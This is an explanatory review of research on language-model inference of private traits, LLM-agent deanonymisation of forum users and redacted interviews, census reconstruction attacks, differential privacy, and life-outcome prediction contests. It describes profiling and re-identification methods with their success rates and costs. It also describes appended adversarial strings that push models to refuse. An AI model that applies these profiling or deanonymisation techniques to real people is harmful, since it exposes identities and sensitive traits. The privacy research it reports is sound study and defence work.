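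*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of whether language models can infer private traits from writing. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes. In one example, a commenter complained about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95% of the time. The accuracy of its first guess ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income, with 86% for location. The researchers estimated that the models worked 240 times as fast as people, who had taken about 112 hours, and at a hundredth of the cost.

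The researchers produced the correct answers themselves by reading the posts and noting what they could work out. They selected forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, and kept only answers of which they were at least "quite certain". This left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 answers (eight for each of 520 people). The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader on the quarter of facts that the reader could confidently work out. It is good evidence that a cheap program can replace a human investigator, but it does not show how often the program would be right about a random Reddit user.

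A later paper, *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes a program in which four copies of a language model divide up the work of collecting posts, extracting facts and resolving contradictions. It inferred an average of 86 attributes per person for 250 active Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferences and agreed with all of those that the program had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. But they too did not know who had written the posts, so they could judge only whether an inference followed from the text. The researchers left out any step that would link a profile to a name.

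*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used better labels, the ages and sexes that 208 Reddit users had stated in tags beside their usernames. The researchers deleted posts that directly revealed either trait. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then inferred age and sex correctly 92% of the time when it simply read each user's whole history. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

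### A test against survey answers

The most informative recent test, Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), used conversations with ChatGPT rather than public posts. 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete histories and answered a survey about themselves. The researchers removed messages that stated a person's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to infer three attributes from the rest.

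They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. They then averaged the F1 scores across the groups, weighting each group by its size.

| Attribute | Language model | Conventional trained model | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

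The model's accuracy differed widely between groups. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it put none of the 59 people over 44 in the right age bracket. It correctly identified 95% of the Indians but only 53% of the Pakistanis, many of whom it placed in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella read a sample of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men, people with technical skills as living in the West, people who wrote good English as American, and people interested in current topics as young. A woman who writes software is thus harder to profile correctly, and an advertiser or employer who relied on the profile could act on false information about her.

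The score for country may be partly due to incomplete filtering of the text. Many of the Brazilians could be identified because they wrote in Portuguese, and the researchers seem to have used their place-name detector only to measure what users disclosed, not to delete the names. Their filter also did not target statements about where a person lives.

For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. Google searches were the best source for gender, with an F1 of 0.90, although always answering "man" would have scored 0.74 because 174 of the 212 were men. YouTube searches were best for religion (0.83) and ChatGPT conversations for education (0.78). The best scores for income and voting preference were 0.62 and 0.52.

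### Politics and personality from writing

In contrast to that weak result for voting, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), reports good accuracy even for posts about other subjects. The researchers studied 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared themselves Democrats or Republicans, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a forum for one side. They asked GPT-4o to infer each person's party from texts outside the politics category. It scored an F1 of 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

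Single texts gave much weaker results, around 0.6. Combining many texts by the same person and keeping only those for which the model's reported confidence was highest produced the improvement. Posts about religion or economics revealed more than posts about sport or fashion. Some words that signalled a person's politics had no obvious link to politics, such as "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music.

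Part of the contrast comes from who was studied. Lee and colleagues studied Americans who argue online and show their allegiance openly, and the model had to choose between just two parties. Zaman and Garimella studied ordinary users in a country with many parties.

Personality has remained difficult to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five traits from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, and another study that found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 for written text. In the second study, the model's stated confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy. Correlations were lower still in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), which tested models on recorded conversations. The best was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. *Mind Reading or Misreading?*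 (2025), which tested five models, calls the task unresolved.

These correlations are no higher than those from Likes in 2013, which makes it less likely that the content of messages would greatly improve predictions of personality, as Stachl and colleagues expected. Language models have, however, greatly improved the detection of facts that people reveal unintentionally, such as where they live. They have also made the work much cheaper, so limiting access to labelled training data no longer prevents someone from profiling strangers.

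Most of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, well behind the best available now. Newer models probably recognise more clues and may rely less on stereotypes, but they still cannot infer a person's income from posts that contain no clues to it.

### Attempts at defence

Deleting revealing words before posting protects privacy only partly. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates, ages and sums of money. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. Across all the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points where the posts had stated the answer plainly, but by only 8 where people had needed the most effort to work it out.

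The companies that run the models could also make them refuse to infer private traits, but in 2023 the models rarely refused. Google's declined 10.7% of the requests, often apparently because a post mentioned a topic such as domestic violence, and Anthropic's declined 2.8%. Refusal is hard to enforce because a request to guess a writer's age looks harmless, and anyone can run an open model on their own computer.

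Khan and colleagues offer a more selective approach, a program that links each inference to the posts it is based on, typically about 3% of a person's history. Deleting those posts reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. Given only those posts, a model still inferred the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for random posts. Users could therefore protect themselves considerably by editing a few posts if they knew which ones, but the program would also help an attacker.

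*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways to stop a language model from inferring a writer's private traits from a post. One rewrites the words the model's inference most depends on. The other adds a string of characters to the end of the post, chosen by trial and error to make the model refuse to answer. Together they cut the accuracy of open models' inferences from about 50% to below 5%. Finding such a string requires the model's internal probabilities, so only the rewriting is available for closed models. The researchers report that a string made for one model often works on others, but an attacker who notices it can delete it. Neither method protects posts that someone has already copied.

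### Weaknesses the tests share

Nearly all the participants were volunteers or people who post a lot. The phone users in Germany had an average age of 23.6, and 91% had finished the most academic type of secondary school. Du and colleagues' Reddit users had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. Accuracy is likely to be lower for people who rarely post. A narrow sample can also make a model look worse than it is, because people who resemble each other are harder to tell apart.

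Self-reported answers cause a more serious problem for the most sensitive traits. Because the Facebook study took sexual orientation from users' profiles, men who hid theirs were missing from the gay group, and some may have been counted as heterosexual. The test therefore measures how well Likes identify men who are open about being gay, not how well they identify those with the most to lose from exposure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method similarly favoured people who are unusually willing to show their politics.

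Testing a model on groups of equal size also makes it look more accurate than it would be in use. Suppose a program classifies 80% of Democrats and Republicans correctly, and somebody applies it to 100 people, of whom 35 support each party and 30 support neither. It labels everyone a Democrat or a Republican, so it is right about 56 of them. Letting it answer "neither" would help, but that is a harder task than the one on which it scored 80%.

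Finally, the clues to a trait change over time, and a harmless remark about a singer or a car can become a political clue years after someone posted it. Posts about entertainment revealed more about their writers' politics on Reddit than on Debate.org. The Debate.org posts date from 2007 to 2018 and the Reddit comments mostly from later, and Lee and colleagues think the difference may reflect the growing politicisation of lifestyle. Kosinski and colleagues, Stachl and colleagues and Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues all tested their models on people from the same period as those used to build them, so their results do not show how fast accuracy would fall. Some traits change too, and Kosinski and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their modest result on relationship status.

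## Experiments in matching anonymous records to named people

Someone who infers a writer's age, job and home town from her posts may still not know her name. Finding it is called re-identification. Organisations that share data have long tried to prevent this by deleting names, addresses and account numbers, and have called the result anonymous. Experiments since 2000 have shown that the remaining facts often single a person out, and language models have now made the matching cheap.

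### Why deleting names is not enough

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites three older results before testing language models on this task. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that zip code, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films per person. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four records of where and when a person was, such as near a particular phone mast at nine on Tuesday, are enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records.

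A zip code, birth date and sex are often enough to single out one person because the combinations of birth date and sex can far outnumber a zip code's residents. Suppose a zip code has 10,000 residents, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations, so the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or about 84%.

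Some researchers argued that high figures like de Montjoye's came from small datasets, and that people would be hard to single out among millions. One estimate was that four location points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of phone records from a million people. Four points singled out 98% of them. Using a statistical model fitted to the records, they estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

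The researchers also proved a lower bound of 22% on uniqueness in a dataset of 60 million people. The bound is so low because it assumes that uniqueness keeps falling as fast as it did at around a million people, whereas the fall slows as a dataset grows. Even 22% is far above the 5% risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. From a sample of 200,000 people, the critics' method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%.

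Singling out a record does not by itself identify its owner. An attacker must learn the four points from another source, such as geotagged posts, and have reason to think the person is in the dataset. Until recently, this required either structured data or hours of a skilled investigator's time, which protected most people because identifying them wasn't worth the effort.

### Matching accounts with language models

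Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent (a language model that can search the web by itself) could identify people from their posts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose 338 users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, web addresses and account handles, and gave the result to the agent. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name for most of the others. The names it gave were therefore right 90% of the time (226 of 251). Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

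A larger test worked in the opposite direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. As a baseline, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to compare facts such as employers, cities and programming languages. When they set the methods so that 99% of proposed matches were correct, the baseline found 0.1% of the accounts and the language models found 45.1%. Most of the gain came from having a model compare the most similar candidates in detail. Without this step, choosing the closest match found only 4.4%.

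People who write less are much harder to match. In another test, Lermen and colleagues used only opinions about films to link Reddit users' posts in a large film forum to the same users' posts in smaller ones. Recall was 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

The researchers warn that their tests probably overstate recall. People who openly link their accounts may not care much about anonymity and may reveal more in their posts, and deleting the links for the test doesn't change that. The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar for more guarded users, since a well-calibrated agent should make no guess when it has little evidence. Precision would still fall with recall. If the agent correctly identified only 23 of 338 guarded users and still made 25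 wrong guesses, its precision would be 48%.

In the LinkedIn test, every person also had an account waiting to be found. A real attacker often cannot know this, and the base rate matters here just as it does in screening for rare crimes. Lermen and colleagues give a formula, which in simpler notation is:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have an account in the pool, and R is recall. W is the share of people with an account whom the program matches to the wrong one, and F is the share of people without an account whom it matches to one anyway. Suppose R is 45%, W is 0.5% and F is 1%. Precision is then 99% if everyone has an account in the pool, but 31% if one person in a hundred does.

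An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. From a test on Reddit users, the researchers estimated that they could still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is fragile because it assumes that no more than about one in a million people without a match would be falsely matched, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. If the false-match rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%.

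The evidence is strongest for searches within a limited group, such as an employer trying to find out which of its staff writes a critical blog. Matching is also easier in smaller groups. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000.

### Redacted interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Within weeks, Li had used widely available tools to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Lermen and colleagues then named nine of 33 scientists and made two apparent errors. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4% (*AgentDoxx*, 2026). The share that can be identified may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants,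 so researchers can't tell a missed match from an interview that reveals too little to identify anyone.

Wen and Li had a language model write 822 interviews using facts about real people, so that the correct identities were known. These people had answered questions from the public on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. Human judges could not tell the invented interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47–48% of the people. Three models identified 15–28% without searching the web, so they had learned enough about these people in training. Most professionals have less about themselves online, so the rate for them should be lower.

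The usual remedy is software that deletes names of people, places and organisations. Wen and Li applied it to a sample of the interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared several remedies on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already traced to one person or a small group, and measured how many facts linking a participant's background to their answers remained after each one.

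| Treatment | Still re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names, dates and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| Rewriting whatever made each person findable | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Rewriting with random noise, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Rewriting with random noise, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59% |

The ranges come from three different attacking models. Targeted rewriting offers the best compromise, but a better model may succeed where these three failed. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found a similar weakness in services that hide chatbot users' identities from the companies running the models, where rewriting the users' messages had a negligible effect on attempts to work out who wrote them.

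### Leaks from published totals

Statistical offices often publish totals instead of individual records, but totals can also reveal individuals. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, imagines a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The statistical office groups the firms so that no figure covers just one of them. Suppose it reports that the beer businesses employ 30 people in North Bend and 50 in South Bend, that the two breweries together employ 40, and that the two publicly owned firms, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, together employ 30. These totals imply that North Bend's brewery employs 10 people.

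The other two firms must then employ 80 − 30 = 50 people. Adding the North Bend total to the brewery total gives 70, which counts those two firms once each and North Bend's brewery twice. North Bend's brewery therefore has (70 − 50)/2 = 10 employees, although that number was not published.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, matched anonymous records to named people on a national scale. The Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics, many for single census blocks, which can contain as few as one person. From 34 sets of tables, the researchers rebuilt a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each resident. With ages grouped into bands, only one set of records fitted the tables in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people.

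The researchers then linked the records to commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, to see whether an attacker could learn a named person's race and ethnicity. Across the whole population the attack was right 41% of the time, less often than assuming that everyone belonged to the largest group in their block (46%). The attack mainly threatened people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of their neighbours. It was right for 95% of those who were also the only person of their sex and age band in a fully rebuilt block, compared with 3% when assuming they belonged to the largest group.

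In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) criticised an earlier version of the Bureau's analysis. He argued that countless different sets of records fit the tables, so a match based on one of them proves little. The later work resolves this objection for the 97 million people in fully rebuilt blocks, but the objection still applies to the other blocks.

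### Differential privacy and its cost

Releasing data without names once looked like a safe compromise between locking records away and publishing them in full. It no longer is, because the holder cannot recall a released file, while the tools for searching it keep improving. One replacement is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes. Petti and Flaxman (2020), in *Differential privacy in the 2020 US census*, define it with this condition:

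Pr[A(D) = P] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) = P]

A is the program that produces the statistics, and P is any possible result. D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much the probability of P can differ between them. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a man reported a certain fact. If ε is 0.1, the statistics can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 52%. The limit is 73% if ε is 1, and 98% if ε is 4, which is hardly any protection in the worst case.

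Programs usually achieve differential privacy by adding random amounts to the figures or subtracting them. Petti and Flaxman examined a trial on 1940 census records with ε, which limits privacy loss, set to 1. The typical error was 24 people in a county, where the median population was 18,679, and 15 people in an enumeration district, where it was 865. As a share of population, the error was about 13 times as large in the district. Overall, the loss of accuracy was similar to that from publishing figures based on a random half of the population. The measured privacy loss was much smaller than the worst case that ε allows.

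Statistics for small places and small groups therefore lose the most accuracy. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* raises this concern for health statistics. *Equitable differential privacy* describes a dispute over voting districts, in which one team found that the noise in the 2020 census biased district boundaries and another found it harmless for enforcing voting rights. The 2020 system did provide substantial protection when Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 data. The attack's success among the most exposed people fell from 95% to 22%, about what an attacker would achieve by guessing in proportion to each group's share of the block.

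Differential privacy does not stop predictions based on other people's data. In 2020, 96.7% of residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified only as White, so anyone can guess a resident's race with high confidence even if she never answered the census. Abowd and colleagues do not count this as a breach. By the same logic, a company could train a differentially private model on Facebook Likes and use it to infer a stranger's politics.

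The US government has now stopped using the method for its main economic and population statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to their publications. The agencies must group or round figures instead and may withhold them as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy.

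Dwork and her co-signatories attribute the order to politics and argue that grouping works for national totals but fails for small areas. The Bureau expects to publish less detail about small areas and groups. Because the Bureau still has a legal duty of confidentiality, the order replaces figures that have a known amount of error with coarser figures or none. If officials keep the detail anyway, they risk the kind of leak shown in the brewery example.

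### Secure research rooms

An organisation can also keep the records and let approved researchers work on them under supervision, as the United States does in its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The researchers can study detailed records without the organisation releasing a file or adding extra noise to the data for the analysis. However, fewer people can do the work or check it, and the organisation has to decide whom to admit.

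A table that a researcher takes out of the room can leak personal information just as a census table can. Staff therefore have to coarsen or withhold some results, or add noise to them, which again reduces accuracy. Outside researchers at the federal centres may still use noise despite the 2026 order, provided they state that their views are their own.

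## Prediction contests and registers: forecasting life outcomes

Statistical offices in Denmark and the Netherlands have let researchers use secure systems of this kind to forecast deaths and births from the records of millions of residents. To test a forecast without waiting years for the outcome, researchers take old data, hide what happened next, and measure how well a model predicts it.

### How a prediction contest works

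In a prediction contest, every team gets the same data, including the outcomes for some people, and predicts the outcomes the organisers have hidden. The organisers score every submission by the same measure.

A researcher working alone can try dozens of models and report the best one, or choose a measure that makes it look better. A contest removes most of that freedom. It also makes a poor result more informative, because if many teams with different methods all do badly, the cause is unlikely to be one team's mistake.

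Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used survey data on children born in large American cities around 1999 to predict six outcomes at age 15. The data came from the birth and from ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. Two outcomes were about the child (school grades and perseverance) and four were about the household (material hardship, eviction, a caregiver's layoff and a caregiver's job training). Three of the six were yes-or-no outcomes, with widely different base rates. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that, among the families whose outcomes the teams could see, 21% had experienced a layoff and 6% an eviction.

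The best model for school grades had an R² of 0.19, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller than that of guessing the average grade for every child (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9). Across the six outcomes, the best submissions were only slightly better than the four-variable baseline. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction method.

Teenagers' lives may be hard to predict from any data, or surveys of a few thousand families every few years may provide too little to learn from. Researchers in Denmark had the data to test the second explanation.

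### Lives written as sentences

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) used Danish registers of work and hospital treatment from 2008 to 2015. Its model, life2vec, treats a person's records as a text. A salary payment becomes a sentence whose words stand for the person's job, industry, town and income band, while a hospital visit becomes a sentence about the diagnosis and type of admission. Each sentence also carries the date and the person's age. The vocabulary has 2,043 words, and one person's text can be up to 2,560 words long.

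The researchers fed these texts to a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It represents each word as a list of 280 numbers and adjusts each list based on the other words in the same person's text, so the order of events can matter. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), the research group behind the model, gives the American example that it matters whether someone gets a job with health insurance before or after falling ill.

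They trained the model in two stages. In the first, they picked 30% of the words in each life, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the hidden ones. They also shuffled the events in some lives and trained the model to detect the changed order. This stage needs no labels, so it could use the records of more than two million people. By the end, the model had arranged the 100 income bands in the right order, although each band began as an arbitrary symbol.

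In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to predict who, among people aged 35 to 65, would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. They chose this age range because death is hard to predict at those ages. Younger people rarely die, and for older people age alone is a strong predictor.

### What "78% accurate" meant

Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that the model was more than 78% accurate. Many readers would take this to mean that it was right about 78 people in every 100. That would be worse than predicting survival for everyone, because more than 95% of the people in the study survived.

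The 78% is a balanced accuracy, here the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that the model predicted correctly. The Social Complexity Lab describes it as the accuracy the model would have in a group of 50,000 people who died and 50,000 who survived. The actual test group was 100,000 people, of whom fewer than 5,000 had died, and the researchers gave deaths and survivals equal weight.

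The paper's main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the predicted and the actual answers to a yes-or-no question. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of people correctly predicted to die and to survive. FP and FN are the numbers wrongly predicted to die and to survive. Savcisens and colleagues used a corrected version because some people had emigrated or disappeared from the records, so nobody knew whether they were alive. life2vec scored 0.41.

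An invented group of 1,000 people shows how the two figures fit together. Suppose 40 of them die, and the model flags 81 people, including 25 of the 40. It then misses 15 deaths, raises 56 false alarms and correctly clears 904 people:

- The MCC is (25 × 904 − 56 × 15) / √(81 × 40 × 960 × 919) = 0.41.
- The balanced accuracy is the average of 25/40 and 904/960, or 78%.
- The ordinary accuracy is 929 out of 1,000, or 93%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives (96%).
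- The precision is 25/81, or 31%, so more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

A flagged person is still about eight times as likely to die as a person picked at random. But precision would fall to about 10% if only 10 people in 1,000 died and the model's error rates stayed the same. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* describes the 100,000 people as a "semi-random subsample", so their death rate may differ from that of the whole age group.

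The supplement also gives scores for simpler methods:

| Method | Corrected MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.41 | 79% |
| An older type of neural network, same sequences | 0.37 | 78% |
| A basic neural network, counts of events | 0.34 | 77% |
| Logistic regression, counts of events | 0.15 | 64% |
| Age and sex only | 0.06 | 56% |
| Predicting that everyone survives | 0 | 50% |

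Most of the improvement over age and sex came from using the registers with any kind of neural network, and the transformer added little. The kind of record mattered more than the transformer did. Without the hospital data, life2vec's score fell from 0.41 to 0.32. The researchers also used the model to predict who would leave Denmark, with a balanced accuracy of 73% but a corrected MCC of only 0.17. Balanced accuracy can therefore be misleading as the headline number for rare events.

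Savcisens and colleagues describe life2vec as a research prototype. The model and the data stay inside Statistics Denmark, which forbids using them to make decisions about individuals. The Social Complexity Lab adds that insurers should never use such a model, because insurance works by sharing risks that nobody can foresee and would break down if companies knew who would fall ill. Sune Lehmann, who led the work, told Scientific American that he felt comfortable building the model partly because he trusts the Danish government, and that he would not have felt comfortable in the United States, which had no federal data privacy law.

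### Births in the Netherlands

Savcisens and colleagues presented their result as evidence that detailed data make accurate predictions about individuals possible. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on PreFer, a later contest that tested this idea on births. Using data from 2020 or earlier, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

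In the first round, 41 teams used a long-running survey with over 30,000 variables on subjects such as health, money, values and relationships. The organisers knew the outcomes of only 1,382 respondents, so the teams trained their models on 987 of them and the organisers tested the models on the other 395. In the second round, 12 teams worked inside a secure system with government registers covering 5.9 million people. The registers recorded income, jobs, education, housing and marriages, as well as links between relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The organisers left out medical records as too sensitive.

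The organisers scored the models by F1, the same measure as in the test on ChatGPT conversations:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was about 0.76. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. Of every 1,000 people in the register test, 150 had a child. The model flagged about 175 people, 96 of whom had a child.

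| Method | Data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, partner, children and education | Registers | 0.19 |
| Best model | Registers | 0.59 |
| Transformer trained on life sequences | Registers | 0.57 |
| Language model trained further on life histories | Registers | 0.57 |
| Age, sex, partner, children and education | Survey | 0.25 |
| Stated intentions alone | Survey | 0.64 |
| Best model without stated intentions | Survey | 0.65 |
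| Best model | Survey | 0.76 |

With so many models competing, the winner may owe part of its lead to luck, especially when the test includes only 395 people. Sivak and colleagues therefore retrained and retested the best survey model on 25 other random divisions of the data. Its contest score was near the middle of those results, so luck does not explain that score.

The baseline of stated intentions used just two answers from each person, whether they thought they would have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. Only 38% of the submitted models beat it. The best model without these answers scored about the same as the baseline, despite using dozens of other carefully chosen variables. Some respondents said they were already expecting a child, so predicting the outcome for them took little more than reading their answers.

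The F1 score makes the demographic baseline look far weaker than it is. The baseline's F1 on the registers was 0.19, lower than the 0.26 that a rule would score by flagging everyone (precision 15%, recall 100%). Its F1 was low because it flagged only the few people whose estimated chance of having a child was above 50%, while several teams adjusted their cut-offs to raise F1. The baseline's AUC was 0.79, so it ranked people fairly well. Sivak and colleagues note that the best models' F1 was three times the baseline's, but much of that difference probably comes from the cut-off.

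### Why millions of records did not beat a small survey

The F1 scores of 0.76 for the survey and 0.59 for the registers are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher for more common outcomes, and 22% of the people in the survey test had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. The survey percentage was higher because of missing answers. One answer reporting a new baby was enough to count a respondent as having had a child, but respondents counted as having had no child only if they kept answering until the end. When Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, only slightly above the register model's.

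They also tested both models on the 395 people in the survey test. The average squared error was 0.09 for the survey model and 0.12 for the register model. These errors correspond to R² values of roughly 0.5 and 0.3, so both models predicted births better than the Challenge teams predicted grades. The survey model may have had a small advantage because it was trained on data from members of the same panel.

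The register model scored 0.50 when trained on about as many people as the survey model. Its score rose with more data but hardly improved beyond about 100,000 people, although roughly four million were available. The registers recorded a great deal about people's circumstances but not whether they wanted a child.

Newer methods did not close the gap either. A type of model that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, won both rounds. One team instead rewrote people's register histories as prose and used them to train Meta's language model Llama 3.1. The version they used was small even in 2024, and access to processors on the secure supercomputer was rationed, so a much larger model might do better. But very different methods reached nearly the same score, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Averaging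 the teams' predictions did not help.

Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among the people for whom both were available, so the two sources contain partly different information.

### A ceiling from biology

Births are one of the few life outcomes for which researchers can estimate how much of a forecast's error is due to luck. Even if a researcher knew exactly who wanted a child, some couples would conceive in the first month and others only after years of trying. Some pregnancies would end in miscarriage, and some contraceptives would fail. Medical research has measured how often these things happen, so researchers can use those rates to make the estimate.

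Sivak and colleagues built a simulated population from the ages, partnerships and intentions of 1,231 women in the survey. In the simulation, people with a partner who wanted a child within three years tried continuously. When they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth were random, with probabilities that depended on age. A few people who did not want a child had one through contraceptive failure. The researchers then trained a simple model on the simulated data, using only age, partnership and intention. No other characteristics affected who had a child in the simulation, so all of the model's errors came from chance.

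Suppose 100 couples are trying for a child and 90 succeed within three years. The best prediction is that all 100 will succeed, which gives 10 false positives. If 1% of all births are due to contraceptive failure, there is about one more birth that nobody could foresee, and F1 is 0.94. If the share is 17%, there are about 18 more, and F1 falls to 0.86. The simulation also gave a range of 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey, and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers. The 17% is an estimate of the share of Dutch births that are unplanned, so it is probably too high for contraceptive failure alone.

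The ceiling could be too low, because some of what the simulation treats as luck may have measurable causes. Genes and pollution, for instance, affect fertility. The ceiling could also be too high, because the simulation leaves out most other chance events. People in it never separate, lose a job or change their minds, and they always agree with their partners. Sivak and colleagues think the second problem is larger.

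The best survey model scores 0.10 to 0.18 below the ceiling. To close that gap without losing precision, a model would have to raise recall from 66% to at least 83%, while all the rounds of the survey contest together raised it by 8 percentage points. Biology therefore explains only part of the error, and the rest comes from some mixture of missing information, imperfect methods and the accidents that the simulation leaves out.

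### Hundreds of outcomes at once

Grades, deaths and births are only a few of the outcomes people might want to forecast, and they may be unusually hard or easy to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, addressed this by predicting 484 outcomes at age 15 from the survey used in the Fragile Families Challenge. They automated the work and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. To keep luck from inflating the results, they chose the best model on one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another. On the outcomes that both studies covered, their models did about as well as the Challenge winners.

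The median R² was 0.03, which means the typical error was about 1.5% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each model with a rule that used only the variable most closely related to the outcome. The median gain in R² over this rule was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

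The outcomes that machine learning seemed to predict very well had simple explanations. The models predicted teenagers' height with an R² of 0.62, while a rule that used only the child's sex reached 0.33. When the researchers added the child's height relative to other children at age nine, the simple rule also reached 0.62.

The median is low partly because of what the survey asked. The 484 outcomes include whether the home was dark inside and how many days a week the teenager ate breakfast, which few agencies would want to forecast. Answers to single questions are also noisy, because people misremember or have an unusual week. Scales that combine several questions, such as one for material hardship, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest.

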